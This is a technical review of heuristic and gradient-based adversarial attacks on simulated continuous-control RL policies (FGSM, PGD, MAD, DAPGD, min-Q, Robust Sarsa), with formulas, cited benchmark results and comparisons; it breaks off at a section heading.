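# Heuristic and Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Continuous-Control Policies: Strength, Cost and Transferability

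## What is attacked, and what "heuristic" and "gradient-based" mean

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to maximize the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). A continuous-control policy outputs actions that are vectors of real numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints, instead of choices from a short list. An adversarial attack makes a trained policy perform badly by making small, deliberate changes to the observations it receives or the actions it outputs.

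### A running robot and its policy

Most experiments in this field use simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. HalfCheetah, one of the standard tasks, is a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation, an action consists of six torques, each between −1 and 1, for the thigh, shin and foot of the front and back legs. An observation consists of 17 numbers: one height, seven angles, two linear velocities and seven angular velocities. The reward at each step is

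$$r_t = \frac{dx}{dt} - 0.1\,\|a_t\|_2^2 ,$$

the forward speed minus a charge for large torques. A step lasts 0.05 seconds and an episode 1,000 steps, and nothing the robot does ends the episode early.

The return is the sum of these rewards. On this task, the penalty for torque is at most 0.6 per step, when all six torques are at full strength, or 600 over a whole episode. A return of 6,000 therefore means that the robot averaged between 6 and 6.6 metres per second, and a return below −600 means that it travelled backwards. A robot that lies still scores about zero.

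Theory usually works with a discounted return, in which a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, while experiments report the plain sum. Two functions describe what return to expect. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, give the usual definitions for a policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

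The state value $V$ is the expected return if the agent follows the policy from state $s$. The action value $Q$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, whether or not the policy would choose it, and then follows the policy. Many algorithms train two networks, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that estimates $V$ or $Q$. Nearly all victim policies in the literature on attacks come from five such algorithms.

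| Algorithm | How it trains the actor | Actor's output | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (trust region policy optimization) | Limits how far each update may move the policy | Gaussian distribution over actions | $V(s)$ |
| PPO (proximal policy optimization) | Restrains updates more cheaply, usually by clipping the objective | Gaussian distribution over actions | $V(s)$ |
| DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) | Follows the critic's gradient towards better actions | A single action | $Q(s,a)$ |
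| TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) | Adds a second critic to DDPG, and noise to the actions in the critics' training targets | A single action | Two $Q(s,a)$ |
| SAC (soft actor-critic) | Adds a bonus for randomness to the reward | Distribution over actions | Two $Q(s,a)$ |

The last column matters because an attacker can use a $Q$ critic to rank the actions available in the present state and find the most harmful one. A $V$ critic doesn't allow this, because it takes no action as input. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) notes that the critic is used only during training. A deployed robot needs only the actor, so an attacker who has copied its controller may not find a critic in it.

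### The attack as a constrained problem

An attacker of observations leaves the robot itself alone and alters the numbers on their way to the policy. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose satellite positioning is slightly off. The car stays where it is, but it plans a route from the wrong place and hits a wall. In their formal version, an adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state $s_t$ with $\nu(s_t)$ before the policy sees it, while the physics carries on from $s_t$. Against a victim whose weights stay fixed, the attacker's problem is

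$$\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid \nu(s_t)),\quad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|\nu(s_t)-s_t\|_\infty\le\epsilon\ \text{ at every step } t.$$

Here $p$ stands for the physics, and the double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change in any single coordinate. The bound $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. On HalfCheetah, the attacker can change all 17 coordinates by up to $\epsilon$ at every step.

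Zhang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a best adversary exists for any fixed victim, and that it has no need of randomness. Its effect on the victim satisfies a recursive equation, in which $B(s)$ is the set of observations within the budget:

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s),\ s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\,r+\gamma \tilde V(s')\,\big].$$

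The term $\tilde V(s')$ is the value of the next state with the attack still running. The best perturbation may therefore barely reduce the immediate reward, if it leaves the robot in a posture that later perturbations can exploit. For a small finite set of states, one can solve the equation by trying every allowed $\hat s$ in every state and repeating until the values settle. This is impossible when the state consists of seventeen continuous numbers, so practical attacks approximate the solution.

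The usual shortcut is a one-step objective. The attacker might push the current action as far as possible from the policy's unperturbed action, or look for the observation $\hat s$ whose action has the lowest $Q^\pi(s,\pi(\hat s))$. Because $Q^\pi$ assumes that the victim acts undisturbed from the next step on, the second objective is correct for an attacker who strikes once, but not for one who keeps attacking. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, therefore regard these one-step attacks as first-order approximations of the optimal one.

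### Where the perturbation enters, and what the attacker knows

In an action perturbation, the policy sees the true observation and chooses $a_t$, but the robot receives $a_t+\delta_t$, where no coordinate of $\delta_t$ exceeds $\epsilon$ in magnitude. The effect of an observation perturbation depends on the victim's network, which may swing a torque from one end of its range to the other or may hardly respond. An action perturbation reaches the motors at the size the attacker chose, apart from any clipping at the torque limits. Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) point out in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* that both kinds have natural counterparts, since faulty sensors corrupt observations, and extra friction or load on a robot acts much like a disturbance of its actions.

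*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets: these two, the environment, the rewards and the policy itself. Tampering with rewards mainly affects training, because a victim with fixed weights no longer learns from them.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has. In the common usage, which Liu and colleagues follow, a white-box attacker knows the model's internals, above all its weights, a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker has something in between. Russo and Proutiere require a white-box attacker to also know the system's dynamics and reward function, and so be able in principle to compute the optimal attack without running the system. Under their definition, an attacker who knows all the victim's weights but must run the simulator to see what a perturbation does is not white-box.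 Below, the terms refer only to access to the victim. White-box access means knowing its weights, and black-box access means seeing only its inputs, outputs or rewards.

### Why there is no misclassification

The techniques come from image classification, where it is easy to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Schott and colleagues give the standard formulation, which is to find the smallest change to an input $x$ such that the classifier gives the changed input $x'$ a different label, $f(x')\ne f(x)$. Policies with a few discrete actions, such as those that play Atari games, fit this formulation fairly well. One can treat the action the policy would normally take as the correct label and count the attack as a success when the policy takes another.

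When the outputs are torques, the criterion $f(x')\ne f(x)$ is uninformative. It holds almost everywhere, because almost any change to the observation changes the six outputs by some amount. A second formulation, maximising the distance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ within the budget, still applies, but distance is only a proxy for harm. The effect of a large error in one torque may disappear in the next stride, while the effect of a small error at the moment of landing may persist. Liu and colleagues even found cases in which perturbations raised the return.

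What remains is the fall in return itself, averaged over episodes because starting positions vary at random. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 50 episodes, and Liu and colleagues over 100 for each of six training seeds. The latter express the result as a percentage of the undisturbed return:

$$\Delta R\% = 100\times\frac{R_{\text{attacked}}-R_{\text{clean}}}{R_{\text{clean}}}.$$

On HalfCheetah, −100% means the robot has stopped making progress, and lower figures are possible. The measure is misleading on tasks where even good policies have negative returns, so reporting raw returns side by side is safer. On Reacher, an arm-control task, the DDPG policy in Zhang and colleagues' experiments scored −4.37 undisturbed and −27.87 under attack, which the formula gives as a 538% improvement.

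### What a budget of 0.15 means

The seventeen numbers in an observation have four different units, so a single raw bound would not suit them all. A change of 0.15 radians to an angle is nearly nine degrees, but a change of 0.15 radians per second is tiny for a joint that swings at several radians per second. Zhang and colleagues therefore applied $\epsilon$ to normalised observations. Normalisation subtracts each coordinate's running mean during training and divides by its standard deviation, so $\epsilon=0.15$ permits a shift of 0.15 standard deviations. If a thigh angle had a standard deviation of 0.5 radians and the thigh's angular velocity had one of 8 radians per second (invented figures), the attacker could change the angle by about four degrees and the angular velocity by 1.2 radians per second.

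This solves the problem of units, but the standard deviations come from the victim's own experience, and a policy that moved more violently during training has larger ones. Two victims attacked at $\epsilon=0.15$ may therefore face physically different perturbations. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) scales every attack with the victim's own normaliser and acknowledges that this comes close to white-box access. Even an attacker who adds pure noise needs the victim's standard deviations to stay within the stated budget.

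By convention, budgets also differ between tasks. Nakanishi and colleagues used 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d, while Zhang and colleagues used up to 1.5 for Reacher. Not every author measures distance the same way. Russo and Proutiere suggest Euclidean distance, and in 17 dimensions a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ in every coordinate has a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{17}\,\epsilon$, about four times $\epsilon$. Liu and colleagues set the budgets of their simplest attacks as percentages of the observation or action but took those of their gradient attacks from earlier papers, which is partly why they decline to compare the two groups directly.

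### Two meanings of "heuristic"

The word "heuristic" has two incompatible uses in this literature. Russo and Proutiere write that earlier attacks used "heuristic techniques, based on gradient methods". Their complaint is about the goal: these attacks do not explicitly minimise the victim's return. Nakanishi and colleagues follow the same usage. Under the heading "Heuristic Attacks" they place four methods:

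- uniform random noise;
- projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps to lower the critic's estimate;
- maximal action difference (MAD), which uses gradients to push the action away from the intended one;
- Robust Sarsa, which trains a substitute critic and then follows its gradient.

Three of the four compute gradients. What unites them is that none trains an adversary on the return of whole episodes.

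Liu and colleagues use "heuristic" for attacks that add noise by simple rules, without knowledge of the victim's weights, and "gradient-based" for attacks such as PGD and the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This usage sorts attacks by how they find the perturbation, whereas the first usage sorts them by what they aim at. Sorting by method is more useful for comparing computation and transfer, since the method largely determines what an attacker must know and how much work each perturbation takes. From here on, a heuristic attack is one that picks its perturbation by a fixed rule, random sampling or gradient-free search. A gradient-based attack differentiates a loss through the victim's network, its critic or a substitute for them.

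| Attack | Label in Nakanishi and colleagues | Label in Liu and colleagues | Name from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Heuristic | Heuristic | Heuristic |
| PGD | Heuristic | Gradient-based | Gradient-based |
| MAD, Robust Sarsa | Heuristic | Not covered | Gradient-based |
| Adversary trained by reinforcement learning | Learning-based | Not covered | Learned adversary |

Neither term specifies the attack's goal or the attacker's access to the victim. A gradient-free search, which is heuristic in the second sense, can score its candidates by the return of complete episodes instead of a one-step objective. An attacker without the victim's weights can compute gradients on a surrogate, a policy of the attacker's own, and hope that the perturbation also works on the victim.

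Learned adversaries are a third kind of attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that attacking a fixed victim is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary is a second policy that sees the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the procedure trims to the budget. Its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Training treats the victim as part of the environment, so it uses gradients of the adversary's network but none of the victim's.

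Some methods fit more than one category. Russo and Proutiere describe a variant that differentiates through the victim's policy while training the adversary. The PA-AD attack learns which way to push the victim's action, then computes the observation that pushes it that way. Both count here as learned adversaries because they use reinforcement learning over the whole episode to choose the direction of the attack.

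Because learned adversaries are trained on the true objective, they are the natural, if imperfect, standard of comparison for the other two kinds. Only the exact solution of the recursive equation above is guaranteed to give the worst case. A neural network trained for a finite time only approaches that solution, which is why Zhang and colleagues (2021) put the word "optimal" in quotation marks. The return that remains under a learned adversary is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case return, and a better-trained adversary might lower it further.

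## How gradient-based attacks compute an observation perturbation

A neural-network policy is differentiable, so an attacker who has its weights can compute how fast each torque changes as any one number in the observation changes. The gradient of a quantity with respect to the observation is the list of its rates of change, one for each number in the observation. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes this gradient with backpropagation, the same algorithm that training uses to compute gradients with respect to the weights.

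A gradient-based attack combines a loss, which is a numerical proxy for harm, with a rule for changing the observation within the budget $\epsilon$ to move the loss in the direction the attacker wants. The rules came almost unchanged from image classification, but the losses needed more work because a continuous action, such as a torque, has no correct label to move away from.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

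The simplest rule comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For a classifier with weights $\theta$, input $x$, correct label $y$ and training cost $J$, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) produces

$$\hat x = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps the sign of each gradient component and discards its size, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\epsilon$. This perturbation maximizes a linear approximation of the change in loss. If $g$ is the gradient, a small perturbation $\eta$ changes the loss by about $\sum_i g_i\eta_i$. With each $\eta_i$ limited to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, setting $\eta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ maximizes the sum, which then equals $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$.

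The method is exact for logistic regression, which is linear up to a final squashing function. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Perturbing the images with $\epsilon=0.25$, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

The formula uses the sign of the gradient only because the budget limits each coordinate separately. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) derives the perturbation for other limits. With a Euclidean budget, the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so coordinates with small gradients hardly change. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker changes only the few most influential coordinates.

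Huang and colleagues were also the first to use FGSM on trained policies, in four Atari games. They treated the policy's preferred action as the correct label and increased the usual classification loss. This failed for deep Q-networks, which output the action with the highest estimated value. A tiny change to the image almost never alters that choice, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. They therefore converted the estimated values into smooth probabilities to compute the attack, while the policy still chose actions as before.

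A continuous-control policy doesn't have this problem because its torques vary smoothly with the observation, but the most obvious loss creates another. Suppose the attacker tries to increase the squared distance between the clean action and the action under $\hat s$. That distance has its minimum, zero, at $\hat s=s$, so the gradient vanishes there and a one-step attack that starts from the clean observation doesn't change it. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests attacks on a HalfCheetah policy trained with SAC, includes an FGSM variant that avoids this by choosing a target action and moving the observation so that the policy's output approaches it.

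### A linear policy under sign attack and under noise

A linear policy shows why following the gradient is so much more effective than adding noise. Let the policy have one torque, $a=w_1s_1+\dots+w_ds_d$, and let the observations be normalised. FGSM moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the torque, which therefore changes by

$$\Delta a_{\text{sign}}=\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^d|w_i|=\epsilon\,d\,w\quad\text{if every weight has magnitude } w.$$

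Now suppose that the attacker draws each coordinate's change at random, uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Each change has variance $\epsilon^2/3$. The average change in the torque is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\sigma_{\text{noise}}=\epsilon\,w\sqrt{d/3},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\Delta a_{\text{sign}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}=\sqrt{3d}.$$

The ratio is about 7 for HalfCheetah's 17 inputs and about 18 for the 111 inputs of Ant, a four-legged robot. With $w=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.15$, the sign attack on 17 inputs shifts the torque by 0.255, an eighth of its full range, while noise typically shifts it by 0.036. Only about one noise draw in ten thousand shifts the torque at least half as far as the sign attack in a given direction. Noise is also equally likely to raise or lower the torque, so its shifts at successive time steps tend to cancel, whereas the sign attack can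 shift the torque the same way at every step.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained image classifiers on noisy inputs to try to make them robust. These classifiers still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM inputs, about the same as the 89.4% for a classifier trained without noise.

The sign attack has the largest advantage when all the weights are equal. In general the ratio is $\sqrt3\,\sum|w_i|/\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, which falls to 1.7 for a policy that relies on a single sensor. If a policy takes 111 inputs but mostly uses ten of them, the ratio is closer to $\sqrt{30}$, or 5.5, than to 18.

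The linear assumption also hides two problems. In HalfCheetah, the perturbation that changes one of the six torques most is seldom the best for the other five. Torques are limited to $\pm1$, so a perturbation cannot push one further once it reaches that limit.

Above all, networks are nonlinear. Most are piecewise linear, and Huang and colleagues justified FGSM by the surprisingly large size of the pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation by computing the boundaries of the pieces in trained networks. Clean inputs and their FGSM counterparts lay on different pieces, and a path in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than a path in a random direction. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues found in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that a learner built from smooth bell-shaped functions withstood attacks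 better than a deep network on two simple control tasks. They suspected that the deep network was more vulnerable because its function is jerky and piecewise linear. If they are right, the slope at the clean observation may poorly predict the network's output a distance $\epsilon$ away.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bends by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. For a loss $L$ that the attacker wants to raise, the update is

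$$\hat s^{\,k+1}=\Pi\Big(\hat s^{\,k}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\hat s}L(\hat s^{\,k})\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the projection $\Pi$ clips each coordinate back into the range from $s_i-\epsilon$ to $s_i+\epsilon$. To lower a loss, the attacker subtracts the step instead. One step with $\alpha=\epsilon$ from the clean observation is FGSM.

The step size affects how much of the allowed range an attack can use. In their Atari experiments, Zhang and colleagues (2020) took $K$ steps of size $\epsilon/K$, which can never leave the range and so need no clipping. But with steps this small, a coordinate reaches the edge of its range only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. With larger steps and clipping, a coordinate can reverse direction partway and still reach the edge.

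The main evidence on how close PGD comes to the best perturbation is from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked image classifiers from random starting points within the budget, using up to 100,000 for a single image. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and its final values clustered tightly, even though the perturbations were far apart and nearly at right angles. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

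The conjecture concerns how well PGD maximises a given loss, but even the exact maximum of that loss may be only weakly related to a policy's return. Schott and colleagues list one modification that accounts for time, Korkmaz's 2020 method, which carries the perturbation's momentum from one time step to the next. Most work on continuous control has instead focused on the loss.

| Attack | Goal when choosing $\hat s$ | Networks it needs | Gradient at $\hat s=s$ |
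|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | Maximise the change in the mean action, weighted by $\Sigma^{-1}$ | Actor | Zero |
| DAPGD | Minimise the overlap of the clean and perturbed action distributions | Actor | Zero |
| Min-Q | Minimise $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$ | Actor and $Q$ critic | Small if the actor nearly maximises its critic |
| Min-V | Minimise $V(\hat s)$ | $V$ critic | Usually not zero |
| Robust Sarsa | Minimise $Q_{RS}(s,\pi(\hat s))$ | Actor and a critic trained for the attack | Small if the victim acts nearly optimally |

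### Changing the action as much as possible

The maximal action difference attack (MAD), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs only the actor. It maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the victim's action distributions under $s$ and under $\hat s$, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions coincide. PPO policies usually output a Gaussian whose mean $\mu$ depends on the observation and whose covariance $\Sigma$ does not. In that case the divergence reduces to

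$$D_{KL}=\tfrac12\,\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big).$$

This is the squared change in the mean action, weighted more heavily for torques with less randomness. A change of a given size counts 25 times as much in a torque with standard deviation 0.1 as in one with standard deviation 0.5. DDPG's policy is deterministic, so Zhang and colleagues set $\Sigma$ to the identity matrix, which weights all torques equally.

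The formula has the same valley as the squared distance: at $\hat s=s$ its gradient is exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the gradient at every step, a technique known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. With $L_{MAD}=-D_{KL}$, one step is

$$\hat s\leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\Big(\hat s-\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L_{MAD}(\hat s)+\sqrt{2/(\beta\eta)}\;\xi\big)\Big),$$

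where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise, $\eta$ the step size and $\beta$ a setting that makes the noise weaker as it grows. The first step is entirely random. Once the observation has moved off the valley floor, the gradient begins to steer. When Zhang and colleagues used the same search to train robust policies, ten steps were enough.

The case for MAD rests on a theorem in the same paper. Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward in absolute value, and let $D_{TV}$ be the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Then the most that any adversary can take off the victim's value satisfies

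$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\ \le\ 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\ \max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound's constant factor is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$. Two discounted returns can differ by at most $200\,R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.01.

A more serious limitation for an attacker is that a large change of action may still be harmless. The theorem only guarantees that no attack can do much harm if no perturbation changes the actions much.

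MAD's weakness is visible with the linear policy, where two perturbations tie for the largest action difference by raising or lowering the torque by 0.255. One may tip the robot over and the other may steady it. MAD's objective doesn't measure this difference, so the random first step determines which perturbation it finds.

### Comparing whole distributions: DAPGD

In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from a flaw in the usual way of applying PGD to stochastic policies. That method draws one action from the clean distribution and one from the perturbed distribution, then follows the gradient of the squared distance between them. Near the clean observation, the two distributions have almost the same mean, so the difference between the samples is mostly chance, and successive steps may pull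 in different directions.

Their attack, distribution-aware projected gradient descent (DAPGD), replaces the samples with the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap:

$$L(\hat s)=-\ln\int\sqrt{\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}\;da.$$

The distance is zero when the distributions coincide, so this loss is also at its minimum at the clean observation. DAPGD therefore starts from the clean observation plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001, then takes ordinary PGD steps. Duan and colleagues used 50 or 100 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 0.1, so a coordinate can move from the centre of its range to the edge in 13 steps. The pseudocode adds the clipped displacement to the perturbed observation instead of the clean one, which would exceed the budget and is presumably a misprint.

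*CIVA* (2026) adapts DAPGD to discrete actions as a baseline against agents that work from images, but its pseudocode omits the noisy start and begins from a perturbation of exactly zero. The gradient is zero there, so in exact arithmetic the attack would never change the perturbation.

Duan and colleagues tested DAPGD on policies trained with TRPO to drive a simulated car in three Safety Gymnasium tasks: reaching a goal, keeping to a circle and pressing buttons. Each policy output a velocity and a steering angle. They compared DAPGD with FGSM, PGD and five variants of them. Every average covers 1,000 episodes in three independent experiments. The last column below compares the fall in return under DAPGD with the fall under the strongest of the other attacks, using the better result from 50 and 100 steps for each attack.

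| Victim and task | Unattacked return | Strongest rival | DAPGD | Extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Goal | 26.04 | 20.34 | 19.97 | 6.5% |
| Ordinary, Circle | 42.14 | 33.75 | 33.35 | 4.8% |
| Ordinary, Button | 9.15 | 6.55 | 5.38 | 45% |
| Trained against PGD, Goal | 24.75 | 22.35 | 21.18 | 49% |
| Trained against PGD, Circle | 39.86 | 38.04 | 37.94 | 5.6% |
| Trained against PGD, Button | 9.29 | 7.83 | 7.51 | 21% |

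Duan and colleagues report average advantages of 18.67% on ordinary policies, 25.38% on policies trained against PGD, and 22.03% overall. These are the means of the percentages in the last column, and one task in each group accounts for most of the average. On Circle, the advantage is about 5% in both groups.

Against ordinary policies, TPGD was the strongest alternative to DAPGD in all three tasks. In its original form for classifiers, TPGD maximises a KL divergence between the network's clean and perturbed outputs. On Circle, the return was about 41 under sampling-based PGD, about 34 under TPGD and about 33 under DAPGD. These results support comparing distributions instead of sampled actions, but they are much weaker evidence for the Bhattacharyya distance in particular.

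The mathematics points the same way. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the Bhattacharyya distance is

$$\tfrac18\,\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big),$$

exactly a quarter of the KL divergence. The factor disappears when the attacker takes the sign of the gradient, so from the same $\hat s$ DAPGD and a noiseless MAD would take identical steps. Duan and colleagues did find the Bhattacharyya distance stronger than the KL divergence on the Button task, at every number of steps. If so, either the policy's randomness varied with the observation, which they don't report, or the difference came from something other than the loss. DAPGD also shares MAD's main weakness, because it cannot tell a harmful change of action from a harmless one.

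### Following the critic: min-Q and min-V

An attacker can use a critic to estimate which actions are bad. Pattanaik and colleagues did this in 2017 to attack DDPG policies. They defined the worst action in a state as the one with the lowest $Q$, and looked for an observation that would lead the victim towards it. Their method computes one gradient direction, tries random distances along it, and keeps the observation whose action has the lowest $Q$ in the true state.

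In $Q(s,\pi(s))$ the state appears twice, once as the critic's own input and once as the input from which the actor chooses its action. Pattanaik and colleagues let both vary when they computed the direction. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the critic's own input should stay fixed. Varying it leads towards observations of states that would be bad to be in, but the robot isn't in them. If the robot is upright, that part of the gradient may favour an observation in which it is tipping over, whether or not the policy's response to tipping would hurt an upright robot. The corrected attack holds the critic's own state input at the true state and lets only the actor's input vary:

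$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)} Q\big(s,\pi(\hat s)\big),\qquad \nabla_{\hat s}Q\big(s,\pi(\hat s)\big)=\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \pi}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \hat s}.$$

Zhang and colleagues found this version more successful, and it is now the standard form, usually called min-Q. *Reward-Preserving Attacks* uses a one-step version. Nakanishi and colleagues use PGD with the average of SAC's two critics, and they start from a random step in the variant they build into training.

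There is good reason to use a random start here as well. DDPG and SAC train the actor to find actions with high $Q$. If the actor has succeeded completely and its torques are not at their limits, $\partial Q/\partial\pi$ is zero at the clean action, and so is the attacker's gradient. In practice a small gradient remains, and much of it may reflect errors in the critic. Taking its sign turns these small errors into a perturbation that uses the whole budget.

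The main weakness of min-Q is error in the critic. A critic learns from the states and actions that occur during training, but an attacker uses it to evaluate actions the policy would never choose in the current state. Once the attack has disrupted the robot's gait, the states also differ from those seen in training. Pattanaik and colleagues assumed that the victim's $Q$ values were close to optimal. Zhang and colleagues warn that the attack fails if the critic is poorly trained or its gradients give no useful direction.

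Nakanishi and colleagues noticed that min-Q was especially damaging to SAC policies trained alongside an adversary. On HalfCheetah, it reduced one such policy's return to 1,823, compared with 2,052 under the strongest learned adversary. The critic of such a policy has learned the value of future states under continued attack. This value is the term $\tilde V(s')$ in the recursive equation for the best adversary, so the one-step objective is close to the correct one for these victims.

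PPO and TRPO have only a $V$ critic, so the substitute is min-V, which searches for the $\hat s$ with the lowest $V(\hat s)$. This repeats the earlier mistake, because $V(\hat s)$ is the value of being in $\hat s$ and acting from there, whereas the robot stays in $s$ and only takes the action the policy chooses for $\hat s$. The loss also leaves out the actor, so two different policies with the same critic would receive the same perturbation.

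The results are correspondingly inconsistent. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, min-V lowered a PPO policy's return on Walker2d only from 4,620 to 4,589, while in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests it lowered a PPO policy's return on HalfCheetah by over 40%. Observations that resemble bad situations evidently provoke harmful actions in some policies, but the loss does not ensure that they will.

### Training a critic for the attack: Robust Sarsa

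The other attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, Robust Sarsa, removes the dependence on the victim's critic. Because the victim's weights are fixed, an attacker can run it, record what happens and train a new $Q$ network on the record. Sarsa is an old reinforcement-learning method whose name lists the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. From $N$ such records the attacker minimises

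$$\sum_{i=1}^N\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big(Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2 .$$

The first sum makes the estimates consistent, so that the value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of what follows. The second sum makes the critic robust by penalising large changes in $Q$ when the action changes slightly, for instance by up to 0.05 when actions run from 0 to 1. Without this penalty, a network that has seen only the victim's own actions can have steep slopes near those actions that don't reflect the physics, and the attack would follow them. The maximum inside the penalty is hard to compute exactly, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. They also widen the range of $\hat a$ gradually during training.

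The finished critic takes the place of $Q$ in the corrected min-Q attack. To see whether the penalty mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained critics with and without it and compared the returns that remained under attack. For ordinary, undefended policies the averages over 50 episodes were:

| Victim | Unattacked | Attack without the penalty | Attack with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3,168 | 2,757 | 779 |
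| PPO, Walker2d | 4,620 | 2,225 | 914 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 | 716 | 1,036 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1,487 | 700 | 336 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3,302 | 1,362 | 606 |
| DDPG, Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −4.37 | −24.11 | −21.74 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 1,870 | 951 | 959 |

The penalty made the attack stronger in five of the eight cases, sometimes by a wide margin. On Inverted Pendulum, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it turned an attack that had no effect into a very strong one. The penalty weakened the attack on Humanoid and Reacher and made little difference on Walker2d with DDPG. A critic that is too flat may hide real differences between actions, which would explain why the best value of $\lambda$ varies from one victim to another.

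An attacker must therefore search for that value. Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained critics with 30 different settings for each victim. A return reported "under Robust Sarsa" is thus normally the lowest of many attempts, which makes it a better test of the victim but a less realistic estimate of what an attacker with one chance could achieve.

Robust Sarsa needs rewards and recorded behaviour instead of the original critic, but it still needs the actor's weights because the gradient has to pass through $\pi(\hat s)$. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) avoids this requirement by perturbing actions and taking the gradient with respect to the action itself.

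Zhang and colleagues also combined their two attacks by minimising a weighted sum of $Q_{RS}(s,\pi(\hat s))$ and $L_{MAD}(\hat s)$. The weight has to balance the two terms, which can differ greatly in scale because $Q$ grows with the task's rewards. They tried several weights for each victim and reported the lowest return.

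## How heuristic attacks find a perturbation without gradients

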